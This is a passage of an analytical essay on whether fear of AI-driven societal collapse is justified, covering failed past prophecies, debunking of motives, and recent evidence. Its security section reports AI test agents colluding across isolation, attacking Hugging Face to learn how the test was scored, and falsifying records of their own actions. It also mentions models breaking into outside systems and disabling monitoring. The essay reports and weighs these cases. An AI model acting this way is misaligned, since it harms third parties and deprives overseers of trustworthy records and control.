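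The uneventful start of 2000 is good evidence against a sudden collapse through spreading software faults. It is less relevant to a deliberate attacker or a misaligned system, because the Y2K bug had a known cause and a fixed date, and it didn't adapt to the repairs.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Laboratory work and atmospheric measurements later confirmed this. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the gases.

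*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) used a computer model to simulate a world without controls on CFCs. Two-thirds of the ozone layer would have gone by 2065, according to *Climate Success Story*, a Live Science report on the research. In the model, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics would have stayed level until about 2053 and then fallen almost to zero by 2058. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin would have more than doubled in the northern summer.

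The model can't be exact, because it describes a world that never existed. It leaves out the warming of the sea by the extra CFCs and some chemical effects lower in the atmosphere, according to *It's official*, a geologists' blog post. It also assumes that nobody would have cut back on CFCs anyway as the harm became obvious. But the basic chemistry is not in doubt. The warning was right, and people prevented the disaster by acting on it. Richard Stolarski, one of the scientists involved, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well.

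Destroying most of the ozone layer would have been a global disaster, though not necessarily a collapse of society. Landau-Taylor cites the replacement of CFCs, along with cleaner rivers and the end of acid rain, as proof that industrial society can solve such problems. He is right, but he also says that most rich countries made the anti-pollution measures of the 1970s compulsory. Some of the predictions on his list therefore failed partly because governments took the warnings seriously.

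People could see one difference between the ozone warning and Ehrlich's at the time. The chemists identified a mechanism that others could test, and tests supported it before the worst damage occurred. Ehrlich instead extended a trend and assumed that farmers, traders and governments wouldn't respond to it.

### Putting a number on the record

Suppose that people have made 50 forecasts of the end of civilisation and none has come true. The figure is for illustration, since nobody has compiled a complete list. A simple way to estimate the chance that the next one will come true is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the chance of success in the next trial is

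(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no successes in 50 trials, the rule gives 1/52, or about 2 per cent. It assumes that each forecast has the same unknown chance of coming true, and that before seeing any results, every value of that chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the estimate never reaches zero, however long the run of failures. A different starting assumption, which adds half a success and half a failure, gives about 1 per cent.

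Which forecasts we count matters more. Landau-Taylor's history covers about seven popular fears before AI: the weapons of the interwar years, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. The two nuclear fears and global warming are still unsettled, so only four have clearly failed. The counts in the other rows of the table are invented.

| What is counted | Forecasts | Came true | Estimate for the next |
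|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast of the end of civilisation | 50 | 0 | 2% |
| The same, with near-duplicates merged | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Landau-Taylor's popular fears | 7 | 0 | 11% |
| Those of the seven that have clearly failed | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Warnings of any very large disaster | 50 | 5 | 12% |

The mathematics can't determine which row is right. A short list gives a high figure largely because it contains little evidence, so 17 per cent is no reason for alarm. The longer lists have a different problem: sceptics compile them by looking for failures. algon33's October 2025 post *The doomers were right* disputes the common belief that past doomsayers were always wrong. Warnings that come true tend to drop out of such lists, because people remember the event and forget the forecast. In the same debate as Baldwin, the British politician Frederick Seymour Cocks predicted that if disarmament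 failed, the nations would rearm and then go to war on land, at sea and in the air. He was right about all of that, but a list of failed prophecies would include only his fear that civilisation would crack.

The 2 per cent estimate already includes the benefit of past precautions, so it can't be a reason to stop taking them. Suppose ten of the 50 predicted disasters failed to happen only because people acted, as with the ozone layer. Then the chance that the next warning would come true if everyone ignored it is 11/52, or 21 per cent.

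Evidence about AI itself then moves the estimate up or down. A chance of 1 in 52 means odds of 1 to 51. If the evidence is ten times as likely to appear when a danger is real as when it is imaginary, the odds become 10 to 51, a chance of 16 per cent. If the evidence is five times as likely to appear when the danger is imaginary, the chance drops to 0.4 per cent. Starting from 17 per cent, the chance would be 67 per cent in the first case and 4 per cent in the second.

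Evidence has this effect only if it was missing from the false alarms, and those had worried experts too. Ehrlich was a respected scientist, and programmers and chief executives took the year-2000 bug very seriously. Eminent people's fear of AI should therefore move the estimate much less than many of them suppose. Experiments on how AI systems behave when they have a chance to escape control are more like the chemists' measurements. So is evidence pointing the other way, such as slow adoption in hospitals or the success of simple limits on what a system can do.

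### The forecasts nobody could record

Past forecasts of human extinction must all have failed, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. People would therefore see only false alarms whether the danger had been large or small.

If 1,000 worlds each faced 50 threats of extinction, with a 5 per cent chance of dying from each, about 77 would survive all 50. Historians on those worlds would count 50 failed prophecies and use Laplace's rule to estimate the risk from the next threat at 2 per cent, when the true figure is 5. If each threat carried only a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, about 951 of the 1,000 worlds would survive, and their historians would see the same record.

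Survival is still some evidence of safety. Of the 1,028 surviving worlds, more than nine in ten are the safer kind, so historians who didn't know which kind they lived on would have some reason to feel reassured. Philosophers dispute whether people on the only Earth there is may reason this way. Smaller disasters offer a simpler check. If technology often came close to killing everyone, it should more often have killed a tenth or a half of humanity, and there would be survivors to describe it.

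The objection is much weaker for collapse, because people survive to describe it. People lived through the fall of Rome and of the Maya kingdoms, and Ankhtifi had his own account of Egypt's troubles carved in his tomb. If an industrial civilisation had collapsed in the past two centuries, people would know. Some bias remains, since a society in ruins keeps fewer records, and Cahokia left no written ones. But the absence of such a collapse is still evidence, and people who warn of one can't dismiss it as they could the absence of a past extinction.

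The same witnesses also show that complex societies do sometimes collapse, so with their evidence included, the record does not consist entirely of failed predictions. The estimated risk also depends on whether one counts forecasts or years. Industrial society has lasted for about 250 years without a general collapse. By Laplace's rule, the chance of one next year is 1 in 252, or 0.4 per cent, but the chance of one in the next fifty years is about 17 per cent. That figure covers every cause, including nuclear war, and is crude because it ignores everything people know about how societies work. Even so, it does not support the certainty with which Lewis dismisses the whole subject.

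The record of failed prophecies is a good reason to start from a low probability of collapse, perhaps a few per cent, and to distrust anyone who gives a date. How much it should lower a particular estimate depends on the basis for that estimate. Someone who expects collapse mainly because famous scientists do should lower their estimate a lot, since famous scientists were also wrong about the famines. Someone who relies on tests of AI systems, and on how much control of the power grid or the banking system people are giving to AI, has less reason to change their mind.

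## The case that fear of AI catastrophe is fashionable and profitable

Critics suggest four reasons, unrelated to how dangerous AI is, why eminent people might fear it or say they do. The fear may flatter the people who hold it, advertise AI products, grow out of an ideology, or help large companies win rules that shut out their rivals. Writers often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence and aren't always consistent with one another. Flattery and ideology would explain why somebody sincerely believes in the danger, while advertising and lobbying would explain why somebody talks about it without believing in it.

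### Flattery and fashion

The technology entrepreneur Messer (2026) argues in *The death of humanity* that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous, because the danger makes them important. The science writer Philip Ball sees similar vanity inside the AI companies. He thinks Silicon Valley has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who build things the rest of us can't understand, and that these men now believe it themselves. In his view, they imply that AI is so dangerous because it is the product of their genius.

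*The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) treats fear of AI catastrophe as a preoccupation of the elite. A group of British peers, MPs and a bishop had warned the prime minister that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Robbins compares them to the court of King Æthelred, which responded to a Viking invasion in 1009 with three days of national fasting and prayer, while ordinary people worried about whichever warlord had reached their village. For modern evidence, Robbins cites the absence of AI, until now, from the Ipsos Issues Index, a survey that asks Britons about the country's problems without suggesting any answers.

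The survey is good evidence that few Britons consider AI an urgent problem, but weaker evidence that they think it is safe. Someone who expects a disaster in ten years may still name prices or immigration when asked about today's problems. The survey also doesn't show why the peers and MPs are afraid. They may be showing off, or they may have spent more time on the subject than most people.

The size of the audience is better evidence that the fear is fashionable. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, although more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, though UnHerd put the figure at over 13 million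 that week. Pessimistic posts also draw more views than optimistic ones. The Star's *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble* (2026) reports that an optimistic essay about AI posted that same month reached 1.1 million views, a fraction of what doomsday posts were getting.

Coxon's later post made almost the same argument as Leike's, so a better argument can't explain why its audience was 16 times as large. People may have paid more attention to Coxon because, between the two posts, OpenAI's models had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026.

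Fashion also poorly explains why the most committed believers hold their views. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and children's parties. Nate Soares kept warning about extinction during that time, and his opinion was the same six months later, when the subject was widely discussed again.

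### The warning as advertisement

Warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful, and people pay for powerful technology. Critics call this kind of publicity "criti-hype", which Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the risk can be real and that talking about it can still help a company sell shares, and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. When he wrote in October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market flotations.

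Social media provides a precedent. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a 2023 article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, recalls the alarm over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that supposedly swung elections with Facebook data. The journalist Joseph Bernstein pointed out that the alarm suited Facebook, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything.

Investors are the most likely audience for such a pitch. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, which introduces an interview with Gary Marcus, describes venture capitalists as betting that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as a person at almost everything, when they should be looking for sound business plans. The economist Servaas Storm suspects that AGI is mostly a marketing concept for persuading financiers. If investors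 are paying for a small chance of owning an all-powerful machine, warnings that it might end the world help justify the price. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) observes that years of such warnings haven't hurt business.

Warnings of catastrophe may not have done much to raise investment in AI either. Nobody in this debate has measured their effect, for example by comparing investment in companies that issue warnings with investment in companies that don't. Nvidia has done extremely well out of AI while its head, Jensen Huang, disparages such predictions. The advertising that companies pay for has a different message. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In February 2026, when doomsday posts were drawing large audiences, American technology shares had been losing value for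 months.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks AI companies are acting wrongly whether or not they believe their own warnings. In his view, if they believe them, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport calls this style of publicity "doom trolling" and considers Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds itself a typical example.

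The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which is that a company's leaders sincerely fear AI but keep working on it because they are sure that somebody will build the most advanced version. They might put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent if a careless rival builds it first, and at 10 per cent if they do. Elon Musk has given a reason of this sort for joining the race. The weak point is the certainty that somebody will build it, since each company that joins makes that more likely. The belief is also convenient for people who would lose a fortune by stopping, so self-deception may explain their behaviour at least as well as cynicism does.

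One of Newport's readers raised a harder problem for the advertising claim. Fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their products were dangerous, and they went to great lengths to hide it. Another reader replied that hiding a danger and boasting about one can both be ways to raise the share price. That may be true, but if silence and warning are both signs of greed, we can't use greed to judge which products are dangerous.

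Frightening stories can also help a company by shifting blame. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball objects to the widespread description of OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue" in the Hugging Face break-in. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. On this account, the problem was the company's poor security. This is a good criticism of the language, but it isn't very reassuring about the risk, because a company's carelessness is one way people could lose control of AI.

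Weiss-Blatt also accuses campaigners of making a living from panic. Musk launched the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, with a $10 million donation in 2015. His foundation supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million in funding in 2021. Weiss-Blatt estimates that donors had given $500 million by 2023 to build the field of AI safety, and UnHerd reports that the total has since doubled. People whose salaries come from these donations have a reason to sustain the fear, but so do most people who work on any danger, including epidemiologists and fire inspectors.

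### An ideology behind the fear

Two critics of the industry, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, trace the fear to a group of related movements that they named TESCREAL in a 2024 paper. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Broadly, the older movements hope that technology will let people escape the limits of their bodies and minds, perhaps with help from superintelligent machines. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, and effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Longtermists hold that the far future matters enormously because so many people may live in it.

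There is good evidence of a historical connection between fear of AI catastrophe and the rationalist and effective altruism movements. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces the ideas to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, whose members worried about AI long before most people had heard of it. The cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, once a major donor to effective altruism, also promoted the fear. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) accuses the rationalist community of fostering salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science, and argues that this history matters now that former members are asking the public to trust them about AI. *Red Lines* (Wallens, 2026) goes further and claims that the warnings of autumn 2026 conceal reactionary political aims.

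Longtermism best explains why believers concentrate on extinction. If a million billion people might live in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives on average, so a longtermist may think even a tiny risk justifies a huge effort to reduce it. This arithmetic affects how much a given risk matters but not how large it is, which someone who cares only about people alive today would still want to know. Longtermists also have less reason to worry about even a terrible societal collapse than about extinction, if people would recover from the collapse.

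TESCREAL explains fear less well. Many people in these movements want to build superintelligence as fast as they can, while others want to ban it. Thelot (2026) similarly observes in *The AI Apocalypse* that optimists and doomers both expect a moment when machines overtake people, but disagree about whether it will bring abundance or disaster. A shared ideology could explain why both sides take that moment for granted, but not why only one side fears it. Bareis and colleagues run into this difficulty when they name the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among those who helped move fears of existential risk to the centre of American policy, because he is one of the best-known opponents of those fears.

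New Lines sensibly argues that people should treat Yudkowsky's ideas with the same scepticism as those of any group that has spent years obsessing over one subject, though his membership of an obscure online community doesn't make him wrong.

### Rules that keep rivals out

In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen accused AI companies of attempting "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests at the public's expense. He borrowed a comparison from American Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers made money from the ban. In his account, the Baptists are the sincere campaigners for AI safety, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government licensed a few large companies and kept everyone else out.

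David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, makes the same charge against Anthropic in particular. A journalist said in a PBS interview shown by TPT that Sacks thinks the company makes gloomy claims to promote its models and raise money. That is really the advertising claim. A company might want publicity that attracts investors without wanting rules that exclude competitors, or the reverse.

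Safety rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose that a licence to train AI models costs $50 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is a quarter of 1 per cent. A start-up with revenue of $40 million couldn't pay it. The best evidence that companies want such rules comes from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models.

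Their later behaviour fits the claim less well. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety tests for the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave the final version only cautious support. The bill would have mostly exempted smaller developers, so it would have done little to protect the large companies from new competitors. Still, a company might support regulation in general but oppose any rule that costs it money.

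The argument about regulatory capture is most useful when applied to a particular rule. Honest people could propose a licensing system that entrenches a few companies, and a liability law could be worth having even if its proponents had ulterior motives. Neither possibility affects the chance that AI will cause a societal collapse.

Opponents of regulation have interests too. Andreessen's firm and Sacks have both invested in AI companies that strict rules might slow down. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023 when he compared fear of AI to an apocalyptic religion. Messer, who says everyone predicting the death of humanity is selling something, co-founded the company Collective[i]. Prominent warnings of extinction also predate late 2023, when Messer claims the alarmists switched from jobs to extinction because mass unemployment had failed to appear. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*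 came out in 2014, and the two famous public statements of 2023 came out in March and May. Critics of the companies also have interests. In *Humor and Dread* (2026), Torres asks for help founding an anti-TESCREAL institute, which might also publish Torres's next book.

### Eighty-one academic papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil studied how scholars argue for the fear, rather than who benefits from it. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic publications, for articles that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". They found 233 results, 188 after removing duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading, all in English and mainly about existential risk and AI. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

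Many of the papers defined AI by comparison with people, using the Turing test, games such as chess and Go, or lists of human abilities. A considerable share also discussed conscious or sentient machines, usually without evidence that such machines are possible. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Treating AI as humanlike is a weakness of those papers, but not of the case for loss of control, which doesn't depend on consciousness.

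Bareis and colleagues also found speculative calculations throughout the field. One paper estimated that building AGI from language models could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Another concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The reviewers argue that such numbers make guesswork look objective and make their authors look like experts on the future. They are right to be suspicious, though false precision can reassure people as well as frighten them, as the 0.05 per cent estimate shows.

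Their most important finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the money, chips, electricity, laws and politics on which any future AI depends. Among the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would slow AI's growth, and only one paper dealt directly with the strategic interests of the large technology companies. Whether a society would collapse depends heavily on how people and institutions respond, so a paper that treats AI as if it developed in isolation is of little use in judging that risk.

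The review has several weaknesses. It uses words like "many" and "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether a fault appears in 25 papers or 60. The search terms favour dramatic papers about extinction, and could easily have missed a careful study of how AI failures might spread through a power grid. Bareis and colleagues admit that the two indexes miss some scientific views, and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Much technical research on AI safety also appears first as preprints.

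The review's search also predates *Gradual Disempowerment* and the experiments and security incidents of 2025 and 2026, so the review is a better guide to one part of the academic literature up to autumn 2024 than to the present case for the risk.

Bareis and colleagues draw a conclusion that is too strong even for the literature they review. They call these futures speculative "wishful worries" that policymakers need not give priority, but a bad argument for a danger leaves open whether the danger is likely. They also assert that powerful companies promote AGI to raise their own value, but a review of academic papers can't show what companies intend.

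### Sincere, early or with nothing to sell

Several insiders insist that the fear is real. TechSpot reports that when Hubinger backed Coxon, he wrote "we really do earnestly believe" it. Newport quotes his colleague Samuel Marks as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Senior staff usually know more about unreleased systems, but they also tend to own more shares, so their greater concern could reflect knowledge, self-interest or both.

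Testimony from critics is more convincing, because they have no obvious reason to defend the sincerity of people they disagree with. Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, though he considers their claims badly supported. Marcus accepts Coxon's account of what people at the companies think.

Some people have also given up jobs at AI companies and warned about the technology. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Leike and Sharma among them. Sharma planned to study poetry. People who resign can still have selfish motives, since resigning can bring fame and former employees sometimes keep their shares. But it is hard to believe that many of them left well-paid jobs to advertise their employers.

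The warnings are also older than the companies. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee it was "demonstrably false" that the warnings were a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns go back decades. LessWrong began six years before OpenAI and twelve years before Anthropic. This shows the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still be using it. Krueger accepts that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mostly frightened of what they are about to build and want somebody to step in and stop the race.

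Other believers have no AI product to promote. On 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned, a blogger published *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026), an account of moving from general optimism about AI to extreme concern. A week later, the left-wing magazine The Nation ran *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which urged readers to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* expressed both contempt for the companies and concern about catastrophic harm. Magazines and bloggers want readers, but these writers are unlikely to want to make Anthropic richer. Their agreement is stronger evidence that the fear is sincere than that it is correct, because they may have picked it up from people inside the industry.

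### What a suspect motive proves

A debunking argument is meant to weaken a belief by showing that something other than its truth explains why people hold or voice it.

If 50 out of 1,000 new technologies could cause a societal collapse, the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 5 per cent before anyone issues a warning. If their makers are so keen on publicity that they warn of catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the danger is real, they will warn about 40 of the dangerous technologies and 760 of the harmless ones. Of the 800 technologies with warnings, 40 are dangerous, which is still 5 per cent.

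The warning is not evidence either way, so the earlier estimate stands. Sumner (2026), in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic, arguing that AI's leaders may be liars and their products may still cause a worldwide disaster.

The result changes if the warning depends on the danger.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Chance of danger after a warning |
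|---|---|---|---|
| A company that warns regardless | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| A company that exaggerates but has some regard for the facts | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| An employee who loses a good job by speaking | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| A company that hides real dangers and boasts of imaginary ones | 40% | 80% | 3% |

The warning counts against the risk only in the last row. A critic who relies on that row must assume that companies are more likely to talk about catastrophe when their product is harmless than when it is dangerous. The fossil fuel companies give this some support, since they kept quiet about a real danger. A company that feared a disaster might also keep quiet to avoid lawsuits, while one that knew its product was harmless could safely boast about how dangerous it was. But most makers of harmless products don't claim that they are dangerous, which is why Newport's story about Ford sounds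 absurd. Nobody has shown that AI companies do this either, and their employees' apparent sincerity is evidence against it.

Debunking can still lower a particular person's estimate. Someone who went from 5 to 30 per cent because of what company leaders said should go back to 5 per cent on learning that the leaders would have said it whether or not it was true. But learning this gives them no reason to go below 5 per cent.

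The ideology argument is strongest as a reason to give less weight to the number of people who believe in the danger. If an insider is twice as likely to warn of the danger when it is real as when it is not, one warning would raise a 5 per cent chance to about 10 per cent. Ten such warnings would raise it to 98 per cent if the insiders had reached their views independently. If all ten had taken their opinion from the same web forum, their warnings would count as little more than one, and the chance would stay near 10 per cent. Real insiders are somewhere in between, because they share ideas but also work with different systems.

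The same test applies to people who call the fear absurd. If an investor would call AI safe whether or not it was, the investor's assurance is not evidence of safety, for the same reason that a boastful company's claims are not evidence of danger.

Motives matter less when other people can check the evidence. If researchers can repeat an experiment in which a model disables its monitoring system, it matters little who reported it first or what they hoped to gain. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's report on Anthropic, and in such cases a company's interest in sounding powerful or safe is a good reason to discount what it says.

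## Is the damage seen so far accumulating or being absorbed?

Public records can settle part of the dispute. If AI is wearing society down, and society isn't adapting, then in some areas damage should already be happening faster than people can repair it. Nobody measures this for society as a whole, but there are recent figures on computer security, jobs and persuasion, and some on courts, schools and scientific publishing.

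Only harms that put a whole system at risk belong in the count. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists four features of such a risk. The harm is widespread, it damages something people share as well as the individual victims, it may be irreversible, and it spreads through connections in ways that are hard to foresee. One accountant losing a job to AI has none of these features, but job losses among accountants so widespread that banks stopped lending against their houses would have most of them.

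Research on such harms still relies heavily on hypothetical cases. For example, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how AI agents that trade electricity might follow one another and make the market swing wildly. The study identifies possible risks but doesn't measure how often they occur.

### Security

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software when hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and their main aim seems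 to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked. Cotra called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones, according to Defense One (2026).

How the attack was hidden and how it ended matter more here than its size. The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. People can't repair damage they don't know about. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once, so this isn't clear evidence that defenders stopped the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner, and California has since sued the company.

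Melanie Mitchell blamed the incident on OpenAI's poor security, but researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models also broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Nobody has reported that any of these break-ins interrupted an essential service.

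Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 ordinary software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. If that share applies to each year's total, the number exploited has also doubled, from fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026.

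On the other hand, most of these flaws were already in the software, and somebody has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. Some companies are also fixing flaws much faster. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any full year before 2026.

Others are falling behind on fixing flaws. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* cites a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since some reports were recent and maintainers may fix flaws before the list is updated. Still, many of the small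 programs that other software depends on have only a few volunteers to maintain them, compared with Microsoft's thousands of engineers, and AI can report enough flaws in an afternoon to occupy those volunteers for a year.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services. Their letter, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), describes "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Several signatories sell AI or security, so the letter by itself is weak evidence. But the figures on flaws and fixes, which come partly from critics of these companies, support the signatories' view that speed of repair is the main problem.

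The newest discovery concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank details and private messages secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the American government before the public and said the findings posed no immediate threat. Outsiders can't easily check that claim because the companies didn't name the affected algorithms, but The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency reached the same view after a briefing.

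Governments and companies have already been moving to a replacement, "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its new standards use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now but will now finish in the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the announcement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

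In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument fails if AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems on which codes depend. Newer codes can also have weaknesses. That same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no working system, and the official standards have survived so far.

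Of the four areas, security best supports the accumulative hypothesis. Society has absorbed the attacks, but the number of known, unfixed flaws seems to be growing. If the number of serious unfixed flaws fell over a year while AI kept finding new ones, that would be good evidence that defenders were catching up. The outlook would be much worse if the share of flaws that attackers exploit began to rise along with the total, or if an attack shut down a region's hospitals or water supply for weeks.

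### Jobs, growth and the Citrini scenario

The best-known account of how AI could wreck an economy is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and shares have fallen 38 per cent from their October 2026 peak.

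The cause is a loop in which AI improves and companies lay off office workers, then spend part of the savings on more AI. The former employees buy less, which reduces other companies' profits, and those companies lay off their own staff to protect their margins. A fall in demand would normally make companies cut investment, but Citrini gives an example of why that might not happen. A company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI cuts its payroll by $30 million and raises its AI spending to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million even though its AI budget has quadrupled, so it has reason to continue.

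The trouble then reaches the banks. Well-paid office workers owe much of America's $13 trillion in mortgage debt, and lenders had assumed they would keep their salaries. Software companies that borrowed heavily also default, because their customers can now have AI write the software.

Citrini published the scenario on a Sunday. The next day the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, and several companies named in the scenario did worse. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports falls of more than 9 per cent for three software firms and 13 per cent for IBM. The fictional scenario may have contributed, which would fit Jedlička's view that expectations of AI could do damage before the technology does. But *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026) also mentions President Trump's decision to raise global tariffs to 15 per cent and Anthropic's announcement of new programming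 abilities, which put pressure on IBM in particular. Nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Citrini.

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, answered the scenario within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his reply. Advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before, and daily use of AI at work was stable. Replacing office workers on the scale Citrini imagined would take vastly more computing power, whose price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Most importantly, companies invest the money they save, pay it to shareholders or lose some of it in tax, and somebody eventually spends it.

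That last point is a good answer to the claim that the loop has no brake, but it doesn't show that workers would be all right. During the early industrial revolution, output per person in Britain rose for decades while wages stagnated, which the economist Robert Allen calls the "Engels' pause". Total spending held up, but most of the gains went to people other than workers. An economy can therefore avoid Citrini's crash and still leave a generation of workers poorer than they expected to be.

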